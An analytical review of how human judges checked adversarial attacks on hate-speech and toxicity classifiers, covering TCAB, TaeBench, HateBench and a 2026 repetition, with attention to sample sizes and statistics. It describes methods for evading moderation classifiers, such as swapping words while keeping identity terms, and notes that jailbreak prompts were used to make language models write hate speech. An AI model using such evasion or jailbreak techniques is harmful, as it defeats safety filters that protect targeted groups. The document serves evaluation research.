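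Readers cannot tell how often this happened from the real rate or the number of accepted pairs. Herel and colleagues report no agreement coefficient and no breakdown of the scores, so an average near 2.5 could come from five annotators who all gave middling scores or from five who disagreed sharply. They did release the human ratings with their code, so other researchers can calculate the agreement.

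Some pairs also seem to have had fewer than five ratings. Two of the averages printed for film reviews are 3.25 and 1.25, which are possible with four whole-number scores but not with five.

The similarity scores would not be evidence about labels even with a larger panel or a majority vote. Annotators could reasonably reject a pair in which one protected group replaced another, although the altered text was still hateful. If an edit softened an insult until it was only unfriendly, they might still find the two versions slightly similar and accept the pair. The share of altered texts that keep their meaning could therefore be higher or lower than the share that keep their label.

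### An earlier test closer to the label

An earlier master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Herel, 2022), came closer to measuring label preservation. Three annotators judged whether the original and altered texts belonged to the same group, such as positive film reviews, and the majority view was final. They counted an attack as a failure if the altered text was nonsense.

The thesis tested three attacks on 100 texts from each dataset, with a version of BERT as the target classifier. One was TextFooler. Another, DeepWordBug, changed single characters by inserting, deleting or swapping them. Herel's own attack combined such changes with word substitution and used an early form of SPE as its filter. The thesis gives the classifier's accuracy before and after each attack, along with a corrected figure that treats rejected texts as failed attacks. Subtracting these figures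 gives the number of changed verdicts and the number that the annotators accepted:

| Attack | Hateful tweets: accepted, of changed verdicts | Offensive tweets: accepted, of changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 39 of 57 (68%) | 34 of 55 (62%) |
| DeepWordBug | 42 of 55 (76%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| Herel's attack | 48 of 72 (67%) | 38 of 59 (64%) |

The annotators accepted far more of TextFooler's texts than the later panel did. In the paper, with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the figures were 39% for hateful tweets and 27% for offensive ones. The two studies used different target classifiers, samples and annotators, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect a gap in this direction, since a text can change its meaning and stay in the same class.

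DeepWordBug's result on offensive tweets suggests that the annotators were judging more than whether a tweet kept its class. A misspelling rarely makes an offensive tweet inoffensive, yet they rejected 30 of the 46 texts. They may have found many of them unreadable, although the same attack did well on hateful tweets. If they also rejected some of TextFooler's texts as nonsense, the 68% and 62% underestimate label preservation. Herel reports no agreement coefficient, which would help to separate a real difference from noise.

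Herel also checked how well the filters predicted the annotators' decisions. On 224 pairs of hateful tweets, about half of which the annotators had accepted, the Universal Sentence Encoder was right 54.9% of the time, little better than guessing, and SPE was right 71.4%. On 121 pairs of offensive tweets, SPE was right 64.4% of the time and the better of two versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder 62.8%, a difference of two pairs.

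The test was somewhat unfair to the older encoder. Most of the pairs came from TextFooler, which had already used that encoder to discard altered texts it rated as too different from the originals. Herel also chose SPE's seven classifiers partly by how well different combinations did across the test datasets, which probably made SPE's scores higher than they would be on new data.

SPE's advantage did not show up in the share of accepted tweets. Herel's attack kept the class about as often as TextFooler did, and did better overall because it changed the classifier's verdict more often. The filter may have had worse synonyms to choose from, because the attack took them from the GloVe word vectors. The thesis describes GloVe as filtering out antonyms, but GloVe lacks the correction that TextFooler's word vectors have.

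## TCAB: crowd ratings of altered abusive comments

Herel's annotators compared each altered tweet with its original, but for TCAB, Asthana and colleagues showed crowdworkers only the altered text and asked how toxic it was. By their rule, about 81% of the altered abusive comments were still toxic, while only about half of the altered film reviews and climate tweets kept their labels, though much of that gap may have little to do with the edits.

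### The texts and the rating scale

Asthana and colleagues trained the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as classifiers on each of six datasets. They ran twelve attacks against these classifiers, counting two software versions of the TextBugger attack separately, and allowed at most 500 queries per text.

Three of the datasets contain abuse. One has comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for editors, and another, Civil Comments, has comments from news sites. The third, Hatebase, has tweets that researchers found by searching for words from an online list of hate terms. TCAB sorts all of these texts into toxic and non-toxic, and a toxic text need not be hateful. ToxicTrap's tweets came from the same collection as the Hatebase tweets, and few of the toxic ones were hateful.

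For the human check, Asthana and colleagues randomly chose 30 successful attacks for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "strongly toxic" for comments and "strongly positive" for reviews and climate tweets.

An abusive comment kept its label if the median of its five ratings was above 3, which means at least three workers gave it a 4 or 5. A comment rated 5, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would therefore keep its label with an average of 3, while one rated 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3 would not, despite its higher average of 3.8.

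| Dataset | Average words per text | Labels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 68 | 81.2% |
| Hatebase | 14 | 80.7% |
| Civil Comments | 51 | 81.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 52.4% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 19 | 50.7% |
| Climate tweets | 17 | 48.3% |

### Word swaps and misspellings

These figures mix word-substitution attacks with attacks that misspell words. The paper's appendix gives the share of labels preserved for each attack, but its division into word-level and character-level attacks needs some correction. It lists the Pruthi attack as word-level, although that attack produces misspellings such as "amateirish". It lists HotFlip as character-level, although HotFlip's constraints include a part-of-speech match, which makes sense only for whole words. TextBugger can make both kinds of edit. The table below therefore puts HotFlip and TextBugger in a separate group.

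| Attack | Type of edit | Wikipedia | Hatebase | Civil Comments | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | words | 79% | 78% | 74% | 31% | 45% |
| FasterGenetic | words | 79% | 74% | 82% | 48% | 57% |
| GeneticAttack | words | 81% | 84% | 84% | 47% | 53% |
| IGA | words | no successes | 84% | 83% | 62% | no successes |
| PSO | words | 73% | 81% | 78% | 52% | 49% |
| TextFooler | words | 74% | 82% | 80% | 43% | 41% |
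| DeepWordBug | characters | 84% | 87% | 84% | 58% | 80% |
| Pruthi | characters | 78% | 84% | 79% | 61% | 50% |
| VIPER | characters | 87% | 82% | 80% | 54% | 35% |
| HotFlip | mixed or unclear | 83% | 77% | 81% | 51% | 45% |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack) | mixed or unclear | 88% | 77% | 83% | 50% | 46% |
| TextBugger (TextAttack) | mixed or unclear | 89% | 79% | 85% | 67% | 56% |

On the abuse datasets, the word-level attacks preserved an average of 79% of labels and the character-level attacks 83%, a difference about as large as its margin of error. The figure for each attack on each of these datasets comes from about 90 texts and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the attacks.

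Multiplying these shares by the attack success rates gives human-checked success rates. TextFooler changed the verdict on 83% of the Hatebase tweets it attacked, and 82% of the sampled successes kept their label, so its human-checked success rate is about 68%. GeneticAttack kept the label slightly more often but changed the verdict on only 13% of tweets, so its rate is about 11%.

The twelve attacks average about 53% on climate tweets, but the paper's overall figure is 48.3%, an unexplained difference. Each attack has nearly the same number of texts, so the two figures should be close, and one of them is probably wrong. The error is too small to affect the comparison with abuse.

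### Several insults in one comment

One plausible reason for the gap is that abusive comments often contain more than one insult. A Wikipedia comment in TCAB opens by calling the reader a moron, then mentions "fools" and people with "no brains". BAE, DeepWordBug and TextFooler each changed only the opening words, and XLNet stopped flagging the comment. TextFooler replaced "moron" with "cretin", which is also an insult.

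Replacing one word with its opposite can reverse the sentiment of a review. One long sentence in SST-2 ends with the writer "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", and BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". You and Lowd, who also worked on TCAB, give a similar case, in which BAE changed "a bad sign" to "a good sign". BAE preserved only 31% of labels on SST-2, the lowest figure in the table, but between 74% and 79% on the abuse datasets. This fits the idea that swapping in opposites is more likely to change the label of a review than that of an insult.

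But two patterns in the data suggest that spare insults are not the main reason. If they protected the label, longer comments should keep it more often, because they have room for more insults. Wikipedia comments are nearly five times as long as Hatebase tweets, but their labels are preserved at almost the same rate. This is weak evidence, because a tweet found by searching for slurs may contain as many hostile words as a longer comment.

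You and Lowd observe that many character-level edits look like typing errors, and a misspelling seldom reverses an opinion. Yet character-level attacks preserved an average of only 56% of labels on the two film-review datasets, 27 points less than on abuse. The gap for word-level attacks was 31 points, so most of it also appears with edits that rarely replace a word with its opposite. If the misspellings were so bad that workers could not read the key words, part of the gap could still be due to abusive comments containing other insults that workers could read.

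A direct test would count the hostile words left in each altered comment and compare that count with the workers' ratings. The public data release from Asthana and colleagues contains the original and altered texts, but its listed fields do not include the ratings.

### Attacks in one direction

Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, but both positive and negative reviews. A worker who called every comment toxic would therefore have agreed with every original label, while one who called every review positive would have agreed with only the positive labels, or about half if the sample was balanced. Workers who lean towards "toxic" when unsure would raise agreement with the original labels on abuse, but a similar bias would not raise it much on reviews.

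Edits may also be more likely to change a comment's true label when the original comment is harmless. A toxic comment becomes harmless only if the attack removes every insult, but a single added insult can make a harmless comment toxic. TCAB contains no attacks on harmless comments, so it can't be used to test this.

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 variants of existing attacks on both toxic and harmless texts, taken from Wikipedia comments and the tweets that TCAB calls Hatebase. They removed duplicates and badly written texts, then used two language models to discard texts whose label seemed to have changed. This filter kept 66% of the altered toxic texts and 10% of the altered harmless ones.

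The difference is in the expected direction, but it does not measure human labels. Human annotators checked samples of the altered toxic texts from before and after this filter was applied, and their results imply that roughly three quarters of the texts it discarded were still toxic. Zhu and colleagues report no such check of the altered harmless texts, where the filter may have made as many mistakes.

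### The scoring rule

For film reviews, the median rating had to be above 3 if the original was positive and below 3 if it was negative. In both the review and abuse tasks, a median of exactly 3 counted as a lost label.

Only the climate tweets had a different rule, because some of them were originally neutral. A neutral tweet kept its label only if its median rating was exactly 3, so a shift in either direction could count as a loss. The film reviews were not subject to this rule and still scored close to 50%, so it can't be the main cause of the gap.

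The climate labels have a more serious problem. *Feature Engineering vs BERT on Twitter Data* (2022), which uses the same collection, points out that the labels record whether a tweet supports the belief in man-made climate change, not whether its sentiment is positive. An angry tweet about governments ignoring global warming supports that belief, but a worker would reasonably rate its sentiment as negative. TCAB would then record a lost label even if the attack had changed nothing important.

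Workers may have understood the two scales differently, which is harder to rule out. A 3 is a natural sentiment score for a mixed review, but some workers may also give a 3 for toxicity to a mildly rude comment. If so, the rule was strict about what counted as abuse, and a more lenient cutoff would have widened the gap.

Taking a majority can also make a moderate difference look large. Suppose every text in a task has the same probability p that a worker rates it on the original side of the scale, and the workers answer independently. The probability that at least three of five do so is

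P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

P is 81% when p = 0.68 and 50% when p = 0.5. On these assumptions, an 18-point gap between individual ratings becomes a 31-point gap between labels. The true effect is probably smaller because real texts differ in how clear they are, but measuring it would require the individual ratings.

### No ratings of unaltered texts

Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of the unaltered texts, a control that Dyrmishi and colleagues included in their survey of reviews. Without it, the results don't show that the attack removed the toxicity from all of the 19% of altered comments that failed the median rule.

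The misspellings allow a rough estimate of the missing pass rate for unaltered comments. If misspellings rarely make a comment more toxic, that rate would be at least about 83%. The word-level attacks scored 79%, so word substitution would have lowered the pass rate by somewhere between 4 and 21 points.

The missing control matters even more for the reviews. Mozes and colleagues' crowdworkers judged that 93% of TextFooler's successful edits to IMDB reviews preserved sentiment, compared with 41% in TCAB. Mozes and colleagues left out neutral ratings, which TCAB counts as losses, and the TCAB figure rests on only about 45 reviews. Even so, the edits alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If workers would also have misrated many unaltered reviews, the gap between abuse and sentiment would reflect the rating task more than the attacks.

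Having raters score unaltered texts as a control would have been cheap. TCAB already contains 909,987 such texts, and Asthana and colleagues paid 10 cents per rating, or 20 cents for IMDB. At those rates, five ratings for each of 100 unaltered texts from every dataset would have cost $350, compared with about $3,200 for the whole human check.

### A second estimate for toxic text

Zhu and colleagues had three annotators rate each of 200 altered toxic texts from their unfiltered attacks, and a fourth decided when the three disagreed. The annotators judged 88.5% of the texts toxic, which is higher than TCAB's figure even with a margin of error of about 4 points.

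The definition of toxicity may explain the difference. It covered propaganda and sexually explicit material as well as abuse, and the guidelines classed even a non-explicit request for sex advice as toxic. An altered comment could therefore lose its insult and still count as toxic. Like TCAB, the sample mixed word swaps with misspellings, and the paper gives no human ratings of the unaltered texts.

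Some labels clearly changed. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an attack replaced both hostile words in "incompetent idiots running Seattle", producing "capable geeks running Seattle". In another, "imbecile" became "knucklehead", which is still an insult.

The results also bear on whether altered texts with wrong labels teach classifiers to flag harmless language. When Zhu and colleagues added altered toxic texts to the training data of a small model, DistilBERT, its false-alarm rate on altered harmless texts rose from 56% to 76%. Filtering out texts with suspect labels lowered the rate only to 75%. The filter was too crude to settle the question, since by the annotators' judgment 6% of the remaining texts were still non-toxic, down from 12%.

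### What workers can judge from one text

A worker can judge whether an altered comment is toxic without seeing the original, but needs both texts to judge whether the edit preserved the meaning. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that label preservation is only a narrow part of meaning preservation. The 81% therefore does not conflict with the much lower shares of tweets that Herel and colleagues' annotators accepted as similar in meaning.

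The workers' question also misses some label changes in hate speech. If an edit removes the mention of a protected group but leaves the insult, the text is no longer hate speech. Workers would probably still rate it as toxic, so TCAB would count the label as preserved.

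## HateBench: whether altered texts remain equally hateful

Shen and colleagues presented HateBench at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They checked whether each altered text still attacked the same identity group, which TCAB's toxicity ratings could not show. Their results give an estimated human-checked success rate of about 71% for TextFooler attacks on Perspective using hate speech, compared with a published attack success rate of 96.6%.

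### Texts written by language models

Language models wrote all 120 of the attacked texts. Shen and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for statements about 34 identity groups, with requests as simple as "Say something negative about" followed by the group's name. They also used two jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules. According to Becker and colleagues, 83% of the 120 texts came from jailbroken models.

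Both jailbreak prompts required more than two swear words in every sentence, so a typical text probably names its target outright and contains several hostile words. If so, changing one or two words could remove the reference to the group more easily than the hostility. The texts are also fairly long, averaging 66 words across the whole collection, compared with 14 for TCAB's Hatebase tweets. A short post written by a person may contain fewer hostile words, so the same number of changes could more easily remove its hostility.

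Shen and colleagues chose classifier scores that match the question they asked the judges. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score instead of its general toxicity score, and the "hate" score from OpenAI's Moderation. TweetHate has only a hate label. OpenAI's service also returns a harassment score, so a platform that used both scores might still catch an insult after an edit had removed the mention of the targeted group.

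The researchers ran five attacks on each classifier: TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and Paraphrase, which uses a small open language model, BLOOMZ-3B, to reword the whole text.

### The two-part criterion

Shen and colleagues randomly selected 30 original texts and collected the altered version from each attack on each classifier, which gives 30 × 5 × 3 = 450 altered texts. Three of the paper's authors judged them. An altered text passed only if it met both conditions:

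- it still targeted the same identity group as the original
- it was still hateful

The paper calls such texts "equivalently hateful", but the judges did not have to compare how hateful the original and altered texts were. A text could become much milder and still pass, as long as it remained hateful. It could also pass while making a different accusation, for example if an edit changed "Foreigners are lazy" to "Foreigners are savage".

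An altered text that names a different protected group fails the check but is still hate speech. So the share of texts that pass is a lower bound on the share that keep their label, if the judges were right about each text.

Krippendorff's alpha for the three judges was 0.788, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. This is slightly lower than the 0.846 Shen and colleagues report for labelling their original collection. The paper gives a single alpha for the whole check, so it doesn't show whether the judges disagreed more about the group or the hatefulness.

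The table gives the share of altered texts that passed:

| Attack | What it edits | Perspective | OpenAI's Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| PWWS | words | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| TextBugger | words and characters | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Paraphrase | the whole text | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% |

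PWWS did worse than TextFooler on all three classifiers. The differences are small for samples of this size, but they are consistent with Hauser and colleagues' study of reviews, in which PWWS often substituted words with the wrong sense for the sentence. Paraphrase did far worse than any attack that edits words or characters, and fewer than half of its texts passed on each classifier.

The sentence-similarity score separates Paraphrase from the other four attacks, but among those four it predicts less well how many texts passed. Paraphrase averaged between 0.54 and 0.59, and the other attacks between 0.79 and 0.92. Across the 12 combinations of those four attacks and three classifiers, average similarity and the share of texts that passed correlate at about 0.6. On Perspective, TextFooler's texts scored higher for similarity than DeepWordBug's (0.874 against 0.791), but slightly fewer of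 them passed.

### Which texts the shares count

Shen and colleagues give percentages without counts, and some of the percentages are impossible with 30 texts per cell. For example, TextFooler's 92.6% on OpenAI's model falls between 27 of 30 (90.0%) and 28 of 30 (93.3%), but it matches 25 of 27. DeepWordBug's 76.0% on Perspective matches 19 of 25, and its 81.0% on TweetHate matches 17 of 21.

The shares most likely count only successful attacks. DeepWordBug changed the verdict on about three quarters of texts, so it should have 22 or 23 successes among 30. TextFooler succeeded on nearly every text, and its shares fit totals of 27 to 30. If no cell has more than 30 texts, the 15 shares cover at most 394 of the 450 altered texts.

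Multiplying the share of altered texts that remain equally hateful by the attack success rate gives the human-checked success rate only if that share excludes failed attacks, which it seems to do.

A similar calculation shows that the success rates on TweetHate fit a total of 120 texts, but nearly all of those on OpenAI's model fit 114. The researchers therefore seem to have left out the six texts that OpenAI's model did not flag even before editing, instead of counting them as successes. If so, the mismatched thresholds inflated the published rates less than Becker and colleagues suspect.

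### Changed identity terms

Altered texts failed the check mainly because the attack had changed identity terms, the words that name a social group. Shen and colleagues trace this to the weight that classifiers give these words. In 1,000 texts from their collection, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the score changed. They then weighted the result by the largest change that any substitute for the word could cause.

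"Gay" had the most influence on all three classifiers. At least six of the 15 most influential words for each classifier were identity terms or parts of them, such as "islanders". Most of the others were negative words such as "inferior" and "weak".

TextFooler changes the most influential words first, so it often starts with the name of the targeted group. Few group names have a true synonym, and their nearest neighbours in a word-vector space may well be the names of other groups. A swap can then redirect the hostility to another group or leave the text with no clear target.

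Not every change to an identity term does this. In one example from Shen and colleagues, TextFooler attacked TweetHate by changing "people" to "folks", "learning disabilities" to "learning imperfection" and an insult to "nincompoops". The attack left the text's mention of people with cognitive disorders unchanged, so a reader could still tell whom the text was insulting.

The weight of identity terms does not explain the differences between classifiers. OpenAI's model had the most identity terms among its 15 most influential words (nine, or ten if "impaired" counts), yet TextFooler's texts passed more often on that model than on the other two.

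### The restricted attack

To test their explanation, Shen and colleagues reran TextFooler, letting it change only words that do not refer to identity groups. The share of altered texts that remained equally hateful rose from 73.3% to 95.4% on Perspective, from 92.6% to 96.2% on OpenAI's model, and from 85.7% to 100% on TweetHate.

The restriction keeps the words that identify the target but still allows hostile words to be replaced. The large improvement on Perspective and TweetHate supports the researchers' explanation, because the restriction would have made little difference if most of the failures had come from softened insults. The improvement is also consistent with texts full of swear words, which stay hostile when one insult is made milder. The restriction might help much less with texts whose hostility depends on a single word. The paper doesn't explain how the program recognised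 identity terms, which would matter to anyone applying the method to slang or indirect references to a group.

The restriction lowered the attack success rate. On Perspective it fell from 96.6% to 85.2%, which looks like a weaker attack until the human check is included:

unrestricted: 0.966 × 0.733 ≈ 0.71

restricted: 0.852 × 0.954 ≈ 0.81

The same multiplication for both word-level attacks and all three classifiers gives:

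| Target classifier | Attack | Attack success rate | Equally hateful | Human-checked success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | PWWS | 93.3% | 71.4% | 67% |
| Perspective | TextFooler | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% |
| Perspective | Restricted TextFooler | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | PWWS | 90.3% | 83.3% | 75% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | TextFooler | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | Restricted TextFooler | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
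| TweetHate | PWWS | 88.3% | 76.9% | 68% |
| TweetHate | TextFooler | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% |
| TweetHate | Restricted TextFooler | 95.2% | 100.0% | 95% |

On every classifier, the restricted attack has a lower attack success rate and a higher human-checked rate than the unrestricted attack. Out of 100 hateful texts given to Perspective, the unrestricted attack would change the verdict on about 97, of which 71 would pass the human check and 26 would fail. The restricted attack would change the verdict on about 85, of which 81 would pass and 4 would fail.

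The unrestricted attack can make every edit the restricted one can, so the difference probably arises because TextFooler stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. When it can replace the group's name, it often succeeds that way and never tries the other words. When it can't, it keeps searching and often finds another change that fools the classifier. A search that took human judgments into account at each step would not need the restriction.

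The human check can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On TweetHate, PWWS has a higher attack success rate (88.3%) than TextBugger (78.3%). But all of TextBugger's sampled successes passed the check, so its human-checked rate is also about 78%, while PWWS's drops to 68%.

Some texts that failed the check may still be real classifier errors, because the edit may have swapped the group for another protected one instead of removing it. Shen and colleagues report only whether a text met both conditions, so their results don't show how many failures were of each kind. The 2026 repetition scored the two conditions separately.

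### How precise the estimates are

Each share is based on a small number of texts. TextFooler's 73.3% on Perspective is consistent with 22 passes out of 30, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 86%. Multiplying both ends by the attack success rate of 0.966 gives a range of 54% to 83% for the human-checked rate.

For the restricted attack on Perspective, the fraction closest to 95.4% with 30 texts or fewer is 21 of 22. The interval for that share is about 78% to 99%, so the human-checked rate could be anywhere from 67% to 85%, even if the attack success rate of 85.2% were exact. This range overlaps heavily with the one for the unrestricted attack. The two estimates differ by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

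The perfect score on TweetHate is also uncertain. Even if all 28 judged texts passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 88%.

Combining the classifiers gives stronger evidence that the restriction preserves the target and the hate. The likely counts are 14 failures among 85 unrestricted texts and 2 among at most 78 restricted ones, a gap that chance does not easily explain. The evidence that the restricted attack also exposes more errors overall is weaker. Averaged over the three classifiers, the human-checked rate rises from 82% to 89%, an increase no larger than its margin of error.

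Even these comparisons are approximate, for two reasons. The judges may have seen versions of the same 30 originals for all three classifiers, in which case one unusual original could affect every result. The restricted attack's success rates also don't match the numbers of texts implied by the unrestricted attack's rates. With 120 texts, for instance, 114 successes would be 95.0% and 115 would be 95.8%, so the 95.2% on TweetHate must come from a different number of texts. Some of the difference between the attacks could therefore be due to differences in the texts used.

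TextFooler changed Perspective's classification of about 115 of the attacked texts. Judging all of them would have cut the margin of error for the share that remained equally hateful from about 15 percentage points to 8.

The uncertainty does not undermine the paper's broader claim that attacks can get hateful text past these classifiers. Even at the low end of its range, the unrestricted attack on Perspective produced a text that passed the human check in more than half of cases. But the data can't support a precise ranking of attacks or classifiers whose rates differ by only a few points.

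### The authors as judges

Shen and colleagues did all the annotation themselves so nobody outside the team had to read the hateful material. The three labellers for the original collection specialise in hate speech, and the team worked from a fixed definition. This is an advantage over using crowdworkers, who may each define hate differently.

But the authors also had an interest in the result, because their argument is stronger if more of the altered texts are still hateful. The paper doesn't report that the judges didn't know which attack had produced a text. They also had to know which group the original targeted in order to apply the criterion. Someone who knows this can often recognise a misspelt or clumsily replaced group name that would puzzle an ordinary reader, so the shares may overstate how many altered texts an ordinary reader would find hateful.

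There is little sign that the HateBench team accepted altered texts too readily. They rejected more than half of the paraphrases and over a quarter of TextFooler's successes on Perspective, then ran the restricted attack to find out why. Still, high agreement among three members of the same team doesn't show that outsiders would agree with them.

The check also lacked unaltered texts as a control. Humans had labeled all 120 originals hateful, but the judges might have rejected a few of them. They would probably have done so rarely, since at least 95% of the texts in the restricted results passed, and those texts came from the same collection.

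Shen and colleagues provide code on request that regenerates six of the paper's results tables, including the attack success rates, but not the table showing the shares of altered texts judged equally hateful. Outside researchers would need new judges to test those shares.

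## The 2026 repetition of HateBench with a newer classifier

In 2026, Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench attacks and judged a new set of altered texts. They attacked omni-Moderation because OpenAI had deprecated its predecessor, text-Moderation, which Shen and colleagues had attacked. TextFooler changed omni-Moderation's classification slightly more often than text-Moderation's. When it could not change identity terms, it succeeded much less often than before. Becker and colleagues suggest that omni-Moderation may be right not to flag some altered texts, because they no longer attack a protected group.

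### Three samples of texts

The attacks ran on three samples of 120 hateful texts:

- the original sample from HateBench
- a fresh sample, drawn at random from the same collection
- a sample of newly generated texts

A text could enter a sample only if all three target classifiers flagged it. In the original sample, six of the 120 texts (5%) already counted as successful attacks on text-Moderation before any editing, because Shen and colleagues selected texts at a threshold of 0.055 but counted an attack as successful below 0.37. For the other two samples, Becker and colleagues used 0.37 at both stages.

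Jailbroken models also wrote a smaller share of the original sample (83%) than of the texts eligible for it (95%).

For the third sample, Becker and colleagues sent the HateBench prompts to the six original language models and three newer ones. They found no hateful texts from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS, so the hateful texts all came from GPT-3.5 and five small open models, all far weaker than current systems. The sample therefore tests the classifiers on new texts, but not on hate speech from advanced models.

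### How well the success rates held up

On the original sample, the results for Perspective and TweetHate closely matched the published ones. Eight of the 12 success rates were within one percentage point, and the largest difference was five points, for the paraphrase attack on TweetHate. TextFooler's result on TweetHate was identical, including the average of 207 queries, as expected because TweetHate's open model has not changed and TextFooler's search involves no randomness. The match confirms that Shen and colleagues reported their experiment accurately, but it does not show that other texts would give the same result.

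On the fresh sample, the same 12 rates fell by 0.062 on average, from 87.0% to 80.8%. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the mismatched thresholds and argue that 5% of borderline texts is enough to explain it. Their figures don't support this explanation. They write that the 0.062 refers to Moderation and TweetHate, but the published rates give that average only for Perspective and TweetHate. On omni-Moderation the average drop was 0.019.

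The mismatch affected only the threshold for text-Moderation and admitted six texts. Even if every attack on those six had succeeded against Perspective and TweetHate, replacing them with typical texts would lower the average only from 87.0% to about 86.3%.

The share of texts from jailbroken models may explain more of the drop. These texts are full of swear words, so an attack probably has to replace more hostile words before the score falls far enough. The fresh sample should contain more of these texts.

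Chance could also account for much of the drop. For a single attack, the difference between two samples of 120 texts has a margin of error of about nine points. Becker and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012 for the drop, but their test treats the 12 rates as independent. All the attacks used the same texts, so a few difficult texts could lower many of the rates at once.

On the newly generated texts, some attack success rates were higher than the published ones and others were lower. They differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points for Perspective and 3.8 for TweetHate, but some differences were much larger. For example, TextBugger's success rate on TweetHate fell from 78.3% to 65.5%.

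### Ten texts at a time

Becker and colleagues also judged ten altered texts for each attack on each classifier, all from the original sample. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they reported separately whether each text still targeted the same group and whether it was still hateful. The table combines the three classifiers, so each figure is out of 30.

| Attack | Same group | Still hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
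| DeepWordBug | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| TextBugger | 26 | 29 | 25 |
| PWWS | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| TextFooler | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| Restricted TextFooler | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Paraphrase | 22 | 22 | 18 |

Excluding the paraphrase attack, 70% to 100% of texts passed for each attack and classifier, much as in the original study. Becker and colleagues report 80% group consistency and over 90% hatefulness for the unrestricted attacks, but those figures seem to include the paraphrases. For the first four attacks in the table, 83% of the texts kept the same group and 97.5% were still hateful.

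Of the 120 texts from those four attacks, 21 failed the check, 18 of them only because the target group had changed or disappeared. Those 18 texts were still hate speech if they attacked a different protected group, but not if they attacked none, in which case the judges must have used "hateful" to mean merely hostile. The paper doesn't explain how the judges handled such cases, so these attacks may have preserved the label in anywhere from 82.5% to 97.5% of the judged texts.

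Results for a single attack on a single classifier are very imprecise. Seven passes out of ten are consistent with a true pass rate from about 40% to 89%. The paper also gives no agreement coefficient for these judgments.

### What the restriction costs

The restricted version of TextFooler again kept the target group almost every time. According to Becker and colleagues, the restriction lowered the success rate by about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.052 in the original study. The table gives the loss in percentage points:

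| Study and sample | Perspective | OpenAI's model | TweetHate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, original sample | 11.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 2026, original sample | 10.9 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| 2026, fresh sample | 11.6 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 2026, newly generated texts | 10.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 8.0 |

The restriction's effect on Perspective hardly changed, so the higher average comes from the other two classifiers. On TweetHate, the increase on the original sample can't come from the classifier, since the unrestricted attack gave exactly the same result as before. The two studies may have used different lists of identity terms or run the restricted attack on slightly different texts. Either difference could also explain part of the increase on OpenAI's model.

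The restricted attack also needed about a third more queries on average, with increases ranging from 9% to 72%. This is a further sign that TextFooler often succeeds with the fewest queries by replacing the group's name.

### Is omni-Moderation right to let the texts through?

To compare OpenAI's two models, Becker and colleagues used the original sample, with the published results standing in for text-Moderation:

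| Attack | text-Moderation | omni-Moderation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | −1.7 |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | −6.1 |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | −4.3 |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | +1.7 |
| Restricted TextFooler | 95.5% | 82.5% | −13.0 |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | −1.9 |

The average fall is 0.042, and about half of it comes from the restricted attack. They describe this as an improvement of about 0.05, but that figure averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction.

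Becker and colleagues think the unrestricted TextFooler attack often gets past omni-Moderation by changing identity terms so heavily that the text no longer clearly attacks a protected group. The model would then be right not to flag it. The restricted attack has to leave the group in place, so they take its lower success rate to reflect a real improvement in the classifier.

The rise in the unrestricted attack's success rate is too small to support this. Most of these rates fit a sample of 114 texts, and if that was the sample size, the attack succeeded on 113 texts instead of 111. The rate was also lower than the published one on the other two samples, at 91.7% and 96.5%.

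The fall in the restricted attack's rate is better supported. The difference is about 15 texts, which is more than chance would easily produce, and the rate was also below the published one on the fresh sample (83.3%) and the newly generated texts (87.6%). Those two comparisons are less direct, because the texts differ as well as the classifier. But on all three samples, the restriction lowered the attack's rate against omni-Moderation by at least eight points, so the attack seems to depend on changing identity terms.

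This dependence doesn't show that the resulting texts are harmless. The judges rated all ten TextFooler texts that got past omni-Moderation as hateful, though they found that only seven still targeted the same group. If those ratings are right, the model misclassified all ten. The proposed explanation works only if at least one of the other three no longer attacked any protected group, and the paper doesn't report whether that happened.

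Becker and colleagues also take the larger number of queries as a sign of heavy editing. On the original sample, TextFooler needed 310 queries per text against omni-Moderation and 222 against text-Moderation, but on the fresh sample it needed only 218 against omni-Moderation.

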